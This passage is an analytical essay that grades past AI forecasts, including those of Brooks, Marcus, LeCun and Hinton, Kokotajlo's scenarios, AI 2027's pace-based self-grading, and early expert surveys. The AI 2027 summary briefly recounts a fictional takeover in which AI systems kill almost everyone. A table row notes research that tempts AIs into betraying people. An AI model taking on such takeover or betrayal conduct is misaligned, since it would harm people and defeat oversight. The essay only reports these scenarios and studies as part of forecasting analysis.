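Driverless taxis arrived sooner than Brooks predicted. He concedes that, eight years before his date, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he described. He classes this as "hemming and hawing" rather than a plain miss. He added that category later for achievements that resemble what companies promised but fall short of it. Waymo's cars have no driver, but remote staff can tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open.

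The cars do depend on these people. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, the requests piled up, and cars waiting for confirmation blocked the streets.

Even so, Brooks applies two standards for what counts as driverless. He now accepts a service with remote helpers for his forecast about 50 cities, but not for his 2032 forecast about San Francisco, which would otherwise be a clear miss. Relaxing the rule for the 50 cities doesn't hurt his record, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to 50 in a single year to prove him wrong.

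Brooks's forecast of a "next big thing" looks better than it is. He also said that someone would already have published the key idea, and Google researchers had published the transformer in June 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would lead to language models. But these models are large neural networks, as he explains in the same review, so nothing had replaced deep learning. He had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. That prediction could have come true even if the stories were wrong, and GPT-3, another large neural network, appeared that year.

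Most of Brooks's AI predictions concern things that animals and children can do, such as crossing a cluttered room, handling objects and remembering what happened yesterday. None is about mathematics, programming or science, where progress has been fastest. His good results are therefore evidence that he understands robots, but they hardly test his judgement of language models.

### Marcus and the wall

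Marcus has made broader claims. He wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. He developed the argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay for the science magazine *Nautilus*.

Marcus argued that the scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding them. He added that they were only observed trends, like Moore's law for computer chips, and could stop at any time. He cited research from DeepMind and Google suggesting that larger models were improving less in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. To show how little GPT-3 understood, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story about a thirsty person who had accidentally added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person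 drank it and died.

Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combined neural networks with symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to symbols, as algebra and ordinary software do. His best evidence was a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

If Marcus meant by the wall that neural networks would stop getting better at reasoning, he was wrong. ChatGPT came out eight months after his essay, and within little more than three years language models had reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That fairly describes much of it, and whether he is right about AGI is still an open question. But he had also written that deep learning might "already" be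 running into the limits of scaling, and that was too early. The comments from industry insiders that he takes as confirmation date from late 2024.

Marcus's case for hybrids has held up better than the title. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on Lean, a symbolic language, though the olympiad models of 2025 did not use it. Symbolic tools have helped language models a great deal, but the models have learned to reason without them far better than he expected.

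### Seven predictions for 2024, turned upside down

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. At the end of the year, Marcus (2025) judged in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. He asked Oliver Habryka for a critique, and Habryka scored the predictions 3.25 out of 7.

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score |
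|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (facts that a model makes up) | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 |

Habryka used an inversion test, in which he wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which fitted events better. This helps with words like "modest", because almost any outcome can look modest until someone states the alternative. Wright had also considered opposites when he graded Heinlein, but he did so to check whether a prediction had been too easy.

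Habryka thought AI had plainly advanced massively in 2024, contrary to Marcus's prediction of "no massive advance", because OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year and announced impressive results for o3 in December. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit measure when practically everybody thought it was imminent, and that it never appeared. He was right about expectations, since a prediction market in January 2024 gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of arriving before the end of the year.

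The result depends on whether the grader inverts "no massive advance" or "no GPT-5", since the year brought a massive advance but not GPT-5. Some readers sided with Marcus, and one suspected that OpenAI had released the reasoning models to distract investors from the missing GPT-5. Few people could argue that now, given what reasoning models have since done in mathematics. Marcus deserves credit for predicting no GPT-5, but a product's name was a poor measure of progress, since OpenAI released its biggest advance of the year under a different name.

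Habryka took the opposite of Marcus's prediction of "modest lasting corporate adoption" to be that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest in American history. He chose the second, because every company seemed to be trying to use AI. Marcus answered that trying to use AI isn't the same as adopting it, and that many firms had run pilot projects without getting the returns they expected.

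Both sides had a case. Adoption was still modest, at about 5% of firms in early 2024, but the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses showed it growing at about 78% a year. Readers also disagreed about whether "modest" described the amount of adoption or how long it would last. If Marcus had predicted a percentage, they could have checked his forecast without having to interpret the word.

The inversion test is also harsh on ranges. The opposite of "7–10 models" is any number below 7 or above 10, and Habryka counted more than 20. Marcus pointed out that there were only about two when he wrote, and that people were surprised he expected so many. He correctly predicted that the number would rise, and Habryka gave him some credit for this by scoring the forecast 0.35.

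Habryka accepted that a grader could defend a score of 4 out of 7, or 5 at a stretch. Marcus called the exercise uncharitable and said he would welcome a balanced study of his predictions since 1998.

### Marcus's later lists and a bet

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. Some were very safe. He predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce that year, and hardly anyone expected the opposite.

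Others contradicted prominent people in the industry. Marcus said AGI would not arrive in 2025 and agents would remain unreliable, and he was more accurate than Musk and Altman on both. He also said hallucinations would persist. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, had predicted that they would be "largely eliminated by 2025", according to Nieman Lab.

He has been much less successful at predicting how people would react to the technology's flaws. He admits he was "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum, let alone at a valuation above $150 billion. He then suggested, with medium confidence, that AI companies' valuations could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's reached $500 billion that October.

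Marcus can also be too optimistic. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, he guaranteed that the model would blow people's minds and "totally eclipse GPT-4", though he said it would still make things up. When it came out, he called it underwhelming.

Marcus's most precise forecast is a bet with Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, which include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. The hardest are to write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, and to make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. If a panel judges that AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage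 will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to break even. In early 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If they were right, his side would lose about $16,300 on average (0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000). The bet's odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and the two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's own probability from them. A win for Marcus would therefore show that Brundage was overconfident, but not how well Marcus forecasts.

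For the first milestone, Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor marks this as correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, an independent review. Since then, the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made the proof-conversion task look achievable. But AI systems still write poor prose, so they may fail both the book and screenplay tasks. Brundage would then need AI to complete all eight other tasks, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. The Riemann proof might not count as such a discovery, because Alpöge chose the approach.

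Marcus is therefore still more likely to win the bet, partly because its conditions are so demanding. One reader pointed out that very few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so a system could fail to meet the conditions and still be as capable as most humans.

### LeCun's claims about language models

LeCun believes in neural networks and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for his work on them. But he doubts that language models are the right kind of network, and he has often argued this by naming things they can't do.

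Some of these claims have turned out to be wrong. According to Gwern, LeCun denied that language models could act as agents at all. GPT-6 Astra's results at operating a computer show that they can, though not always reliably.

Taylor made the same kind of mistake with a more precise test. In 2023 she wrote a word puzzle requiring 20 words with certain repetitions, and predicted that in 2025 AI would probably still fail at it or at something similar that people find easy. She has since said that she was wrong and that she underestimated reasoning models in particular. Because she had published the exact prompt, the result was hard to dispute.

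LeCun's examples of physical tasks that AI can't do have held up longer. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he asks why AI systems can't clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old learns in one go. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes him saying "we can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence". No home robot can do these chores yet, and in January 2026 Brooks knew of none that could get around a cluttered house and handle even a single step.

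LeCun argues from such examples that language models don't understand the physical world and so are not a route to human-level AI. The tests these models have passed don't refute his claim. They show that a network can learn more from text than he expected, but not that it can learn everything that way.

The tests they still fail don't prove it either. A robot may be unable to fill a dishwasher because its hands are clumsy, which a better language model would not fix. Brooks blames poor hands and force sensing as well as the training methods.

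Comparisons with animals have also been a poor guide to the order in which AI gains abilities. Brooks, like LeCun, measures AI's progress against animals. He expects AI at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030 and a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog no earlier than 2048. Language models reached research mathematics without passing through these stages or Moravec's. If AGI means the ability to do human *cognitive* tasks, a system might reach it without ever matching the abilities of a cat.

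Even if AGI arrives, it will be hard to say who was right, because developers now train language models on images as well as text, add reinforcement learning and connect them to other software. If such a system reached human level, LeCun could say that it was no longer just a language model, and his critics could say that it had grown out of one. A fair test, agreed in advance, might be whether the core of the system was still a network trained to predict the next piece of text.

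The two sides disagree less about dates. In 2024 LeCun said that with luck human-level AI might come "within a decade or so, maybe two", or roughly 2034 to 2044. That range is later than Legg's date but includes 2040, the date Cotra gave in 2022.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made the opposite mistake in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus quotes this in the Nautilus essay and adds that by 2022 AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Marcus was therefore right about radiology, where the leading expert on deep learning was wrong, but the same essay was wrong about how soon deep learning would hit its limits.

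Hinton's remark combined a forecast with advice. The forecast, that deep learning would read scans better than people, was partly right. In January 2020 Google researchers reported a system that had outperformed all six radiologists in a study of mammograms. The advice made sense only if software could also do the rest of radiologists' work, since hospitals would otherwise still need them. Marcus noted that the systems could interpret images but had little or no ability to understand the patient's written history, and that dirt on an image could cause errors.

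His advice could have done harm. American doctors train for about five years after medical school to become radiologists, so those who started in 2016 qualified in about 2021, when hospitals still needed them.

### Ability and adoption

A system must be able to do a job before anyone can use it for that job, so widespread use by a given date is never more likely than the ability itself. In symbols,

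P(adopted by a date) = P(able by that date) × P(adopted by that date, if able by then)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will be able to do some office job by 2030, and a 40% chance that, if it can, most firms will be using it for that job by then. Her probability of widespread use is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%, so she should bet against it even though she expects AI to be able to do the job. Sceptics can therefore win many bets about adoption without being right about what AI can do.

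Forecasts of slower progress did well in 2025. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes an OpenAI agent that spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. The agent's limited ability was part of the problem in that case. In other cases, as Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, says in Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026), AI is able to do the work, but companies have to build software and change how they work before they can use it. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Taylor quotes, predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

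Adoption isn't always slow, though. Investors kept funding AI companies despite hallucinations, contrary to what Marcus expected. Brooks admits he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would expand its use of the Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 total launches to 582 in eight years.

Programming has changed faster than any other kind of office work. Code is text, programmers already divide it into small parts, and they can find many mistakes quickly by running it. Levie thinks other office work is ten times messier. AI developers spend much of their time programming, so they are among the first to see a new ability put to use, and they may expect the same speed in jobs where results are harder to check.

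## Daniel Kokotajlo's year-by-year scenarios

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of the next few years in which he tried to forecast what AI would be able to do and how people would use it. He later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, a co-author of that scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in 2021, and then listed several things he got wrong.

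### The essay of 2021

The essay has a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote his best guess about the first year, treated it as fact while working out the second, and so on. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he kept asking what developers would obviously do next with the technology they had. In 2021 they had models that predicted text. The next step was to train them to write it well, which would produce chatbots. After that, developers would let a model write "notes to self" before answering, as reasoning models now do. Finally, they would have several models call on one another and check one another's work. Kokotajlo called these groups "bureaucracies", and they resemble today's systems of cooperating agents.

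His main claims were:

- 2022: the hype builds, and developers start to experiment with bureaucracies.
- 2023: the largest models have about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue repays the cost within a year or so.
- 2024: models stop growing, the hype fades, the chip shortage eases and AI propaganda spreads, while the United States and China fight over chips.
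- 2025: developers care more about running models for longer than about making them bigger, and capable agents appear.
- 2026: AI assistants arrive, and the internet has split into political camps that each use their own technology.

### Spicer's grades for 2022 to 2024

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (Spicer, 2025) extracted 35 predictions from the scenario's first three years and graded them on Arb's scales for correctness and difficulty. The last column leaves out ambiguous cases, as Karnofsky did for the science fiction writers.

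| Year | Right | Ambiguous | Wrong | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 83% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 58% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 73% |

If the ambiguous cases count as misses, the overall rate is 54%. Either figure is good for a story that Kokotajlo never offered as a list of separate predictions. Spicer rated the difficulty of all seven failed predictions at 3 or more, so none was easy. He thought the technical claims were more accurate than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had slightly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

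Spicer also multiplied correctness by difficulty to get a score he called smartness. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 and Asimov 2.50, but Spicer warns that the comparison is unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. Multiplying the two scores favours bold writers. For example, a near miss on a prediction of difficulty 5 earns five points, one more than a clear hit on a prediction of difficulty 2.

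The grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, with a quick search where he was unsure. He changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, so the grading wasn't fully independent. Some claims, such as "the hype is building", were too vague to test.

Spicer had OpenAI's o3-mini extract predictions from the same text, and it found two valid ones that he had missed, including one that contained the words "I predict". The model was much worse at grading. Its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it gave a confident grade to an event that it had dated to 2030.

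Even Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions are open to dispute. Spicer admired the claim that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the model he first cited had used less than a tenth of that. A reader pointed him to xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵, which is much closer. Spicer also admired the claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024, but Collier counted it as a miss because some companies did, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

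### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

Collier and Kokotajlo went through the remaining years in 2026. The table grades ten of the predictions they discussed, on Arb's correctness scale.

| Prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | Reasoning models did this from late 2024 | 2 |
| 2025: agents use computers, browse the web and work for long periods | Several companies sold such agents, though they were unreliable | 2 |
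| 2025: they learn this by playing games such as Diplomacy | Developers trained them on coding, mathematics and web research | 0 |
| 2025: safety researchers tempt AIs to betray people, and then argue about the results | This happened often | 2 |
| 2025: a popular LessWrong post turns out to be mostly AI-written | Neither could recall one | 0 |
| 2026: the age of the AI assistant begins | Assistants are in wide use | 2 |
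| 2026: assistants play video games with their users | This is too expensive to be worth offering | 0 |
| 2026: hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Kokotajlo puts the number in the billions | 2 |
| 2026: chatbots give more interesting answers about their feelings than a flat denial | Some do, but companies differ | 1 |
| 2026: liberals and conservatives use separate technology | Musk bought Twitter, but people of all views still use it | 0 |

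He was right on five of the nine unambiguous claims, about the same rate as for 2024. But these are the claims that two people found worth discussing, so they may not be typical of the whole text.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he was "probably just wrong" about propaganda, but that the effect might be as big as he had predicted without anyone noticing, since the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. That may be true, but a grader can't give credit for an effect that nobody has detected.

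Kokotajlo rejects Collier's suggestion that he expects too much of the physical world, although he admits he overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He points out that he also predicted there would be no self-driving cars. That was too pessimistic, since Waymo runs driverless taxis in several cities. Some other events also happened sooner than he predicted. Alexander notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and that an AI first beat people at Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025.

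### Ten likely claims make an unlikely story

Suppose a story makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true. The writer should expect about eight of them to happen. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

If a story makes 35 independent claims, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 1 in 2,500. Claims in a real story are not independent, since several may depend on the same fact, such as how fast spending on computers grows. If the claims were either all true or all false, the chance that the whole story came true would be 80%. Most scenarios fall between these extremes, so a grader should look at what share of the claims came true and whether the most important ones did.

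Detail also misleads readers. Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Yet every added detail makes the story less likely to be true. Kokotajlo thinks the detail is worth having because it reveals gaps in a writer's reasoning and raises questions nobody had asked. He says he would never have thought about how chatbots would describe themselves if he hadn't had to write that part of the story.

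Choosing the most likely event at every step also leaves out events that are unlikely in any one month but likely over a longer period. Lifland gives the example of something "super crazy" that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, but it has a 52% chance (1 − 0.97²⁴) of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably included too few such surprises.

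The same habit can make a scenario move too fast. Suppose each of five steps will most likely take four months, but occasional long delays raise the average to six. A scenario that uses the most likely time for each step ends after 20 months, although the five steps take 30 months on average.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its systems are close to doing all of its programming. Each generation then helps to build the next, and by the end of the year the systems are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. China steals OpenBrain's model, and the two countries race. In one ending the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, and in the other the company slows down for a few months and people survive.

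The title "AI 2027" suggests more certainty than the authors had. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when the team began writing in 2024, but it moved later before they finished. By then, shifting the whole plot a year later would have been a lot of work.

### Grading by pace

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. It checked which were right and estimated how fast real progress was compared with the scenario. If a measure reaches some level after six months in the scenario but actually takes nine, the pace is 6 ÷ 9, or 67%.

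They estimated that overall progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at around $20 billion a year against $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, were far behind. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, though the authors admit that some were already true at publication.

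A scenario that starts in April 2025 and runs at a constant fraction of its planned speed gives these dates:

| Pace | AI does all coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 50% | October 2028 | October 2030 |
| 25% | April 2032 | April 2036 |

Grading each prediction as right or wrong would obscure most of this, because every late event would count as a failure. Even if events moved at a quarter of the predicted speed, the scenario would still imply superintelligence in the 2030s.

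But the method also lets forecasters excuse a lot. It treats a late scenario as slow rather than wrong, and the team has not said how slow events would have to be to refute it. The method does include a check on whether events are "veering off in a different direction", but the team makes that judgment itself. Some failures also can't be measured as a pace. For example, the scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and nothing suggests that this is happening.

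The result depends on which measures the grader includes and how the grader averages them. The mean across the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. To their credit, they preferred this lower figure even though it made them look worse.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. Part of the evidence had changed, because they had dropped old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had fallen far short. Their largest error was now in public awareness of AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen in advance. They wondered whether they should have used another measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them. One reader replied that their impression came from the sort of people they talk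 to, and that he trusted the survey more. They accepted that a stranger should trust the survey over their impression. They also suggested leaving the category out, because public awareness doesn't affect how quickly AI improves. That is reasonable for forecasting a date, but the scenario still included the prediction, which was wrong.

The plot depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research. By February, this speed-up had progressed at only about 17% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project says that figure is arguably too harsh. A METR experiment published after the scenario found that programmers took longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, so the project had started from too high an estimate. It thinks the speed-up had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower level. Readers still doubted the data, most of which came from people estimating their own productivity.

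The same measure has since moved to the other extreme. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), posted on 10 November, uses METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that AI has made progress at the company 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate covers only one measure at one company, so it isn't a new overall grade. METR's own range for the total acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times.

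### Dates that moved

After publishing the scenario, the authors moved their dates later, and then earlier again. The table has to mix several milestones. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than lose the AI. A superhuman AI researcher is one good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI.

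| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 (median) |
| April 2025 | The team | AGI | 2027 (most likely year) |
| About January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (median) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The team | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |

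A forecaster should change her forecast when she learns something relevant, but she shouldn't be able to predict which way it will move. If she expects her 50% to become 40% next month, she should say 40% now. If she follows this rule, the squares of all her changes, including the last one to 0 or 1 when the question resolves, should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is her first probability. For a first forecast of 50%, that is 0.25. Suppose she goes from 50% to 30% and then to 60% before the event happens. Her squared changes are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.29, close to the expected 0.25. Totals far above the expected figure over many questions would suggest that she overreacts to news.

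We can't run this test on the medians above, but we can still check the reasons for each revision. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites new data from METR, which showed that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than the three had thought. Kokotajlo put the doubling time at about four months. He also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to manage, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change of judgement alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

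The November revision surprised the authors. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. If METR is right, that forecast gets a log score worse than −3.2. thezvi thinks many people were correcting their own earlier failure to update, and should have changed their views months before the METR report. If he is right, the authors' August forecast was an avoidable mistake.

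A grader should therefore score each published forecast separately. If AGI arrives in 2027, the 2025 scenario will deserve great credit for its date, and the forecasts from early 2026 will lose some credit. The authors can't claim both that they were right in 2025 and that they were sensible to move away from that forecast.

They have also changed what they are forecasting. Since August their dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a missed date won't count against them. The change makes the forecasts more useful for deciding whether to slow AI development, but harder to score.

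### Was the second scenario easier?

Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* was arguably the easier forecast because it looked less far ahead. By 2025, many people who followed AI closely also expected events like those in its opening chapters. The 2021 essay was less obvious to outsiders, although Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic found it about right at the time.

But he also pointed out that the new scenario has to get more technological changes right. The old one went from text predictors to agents in a few steps. *AI 2027* adds huge groups of cooperating AIs, systems that keep learning while they work, new network designs, and then an intelligence explosion. Its account of 2025 and 2026 was the easier part to predict, and success there is little evidence of whether an explosion will follow.

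Outside checks have so far mostly covered the part of the scenario that was easier to predict. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that reality was only about a month behind the scenario by the end of September 2025. By one reader's count, four months of predicted progress had taken five, a pace of 80%, which is faster than the scenario's authors estimated for the year.

Naam is far more critical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that *AI 2027* relied on benchmark tasks, which are tidier than real work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that the scenario overstated this length by more than a hundredfold. *AI 2027* had warned that there might be a large gap. If the task length doubles every four months, a factor of 100 amounts to a delay of a little over two years,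 but Naam finds that the length at OpenAI is growing more slowly than the scenario predicted, so the gap is widening.

This undermines one of the team's best grades, since they had found METR's time horizons for coding almost exactly on pace. But AI is improving quickly at real tasks too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

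The evidence for the newest assessment is also hard to check because of Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and that even Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for less of the acceleration, and reality may not be ahead of the scenario.

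The authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, while thezvi puts the chance somewhat below 50%. The forecast has a deadline but may be hard to grade. Its definition of a superhuman AI researcher depends on which a company would choose if it could keep only its AI or the best human researchers in the world, and no company will ever face that choice.

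## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Legg, Gwern and Kokotajlo deserve credit only for foreseeing what other informed people didn't. Surveys and forecasting tournaments are the best record of what those people expected, because the organisers asked everyone the same questions and kept all the answers, including the wrong ones.

### Early polls and a collection of old predictions

In 2009, the year of Legg's blog post, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for AGI researchers (*How long until human-level AI?*, 2011). The median answers, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, were a 10% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Legg's curve left only about 5% for dates after early 2040. Passing a Turing test isn't quite the same as "roughly human level AGI", so the comparison is loose. But Legg's date was early,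 and he was unusually sure of it, even compared with people who had made AGI their career.

The attendees also gave dates assuming extra research funding, which was $100 billion for most of them but $1 billion for some because of a typing error. The extra money moved their dates by only a few years. That now looks like a mistake, since expensive training runs have driven so much of the progress since then. They also disagreed about whether a machine would pass a Turing test before it could do Nobel-quality science, and that uncertainty looks reasonable in hindsight.

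Two years later, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) polled attendees at a conference in Oxford and got later dates, with a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that polling a small, self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular".

The oldest known survey is from 1972. Muehlhauser (2016) reports that of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022, so by most definitions the largest group was right. Much of early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism comes from a few famous quotations. In one of the best known, Marvin Minsky supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it and Muehlhauser doubts the quotation.

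People who publish predictions may differ from people who answer a questionnaire. *How We're Predicting AI* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong, who later organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor had given a range.

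The dates in the AI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed were often 50 years apart. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). A date in that range makes the subject sound important, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

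Legg's forecast dates of 2025 and 2028 were 16 and 19 years away when he published them, so distance alone could not distinguish his forecast from a conventional guess. Better evidence in his favour is that he had been giving 2025 for ten years. Someone following the convention would have kept postponing the date.

### The error about experts

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, came from a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the conclusion two years later in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

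Katja Grace (2016), who runs the AI Impacts surveys, noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained judgement, so they counted experts who gave reasons as non-experts. Moravec, Kurzweil, Brooks and Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

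Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by profession:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect success in 10 to 25 years, although the groups were small. They may have known more about the problem, or they may have entered the field because they were already optimistic. The corrected data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show that experts are accurate.

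Armstrong and Sotala also argue, independently of the spreadsheet, that people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets such feedback on the arrival of AGI. In the 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues use a historical example to warn that credentials can mislead. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, had excellent credentials, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field's optimism in the 1960s, was much closer to the truth.

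### The AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2026

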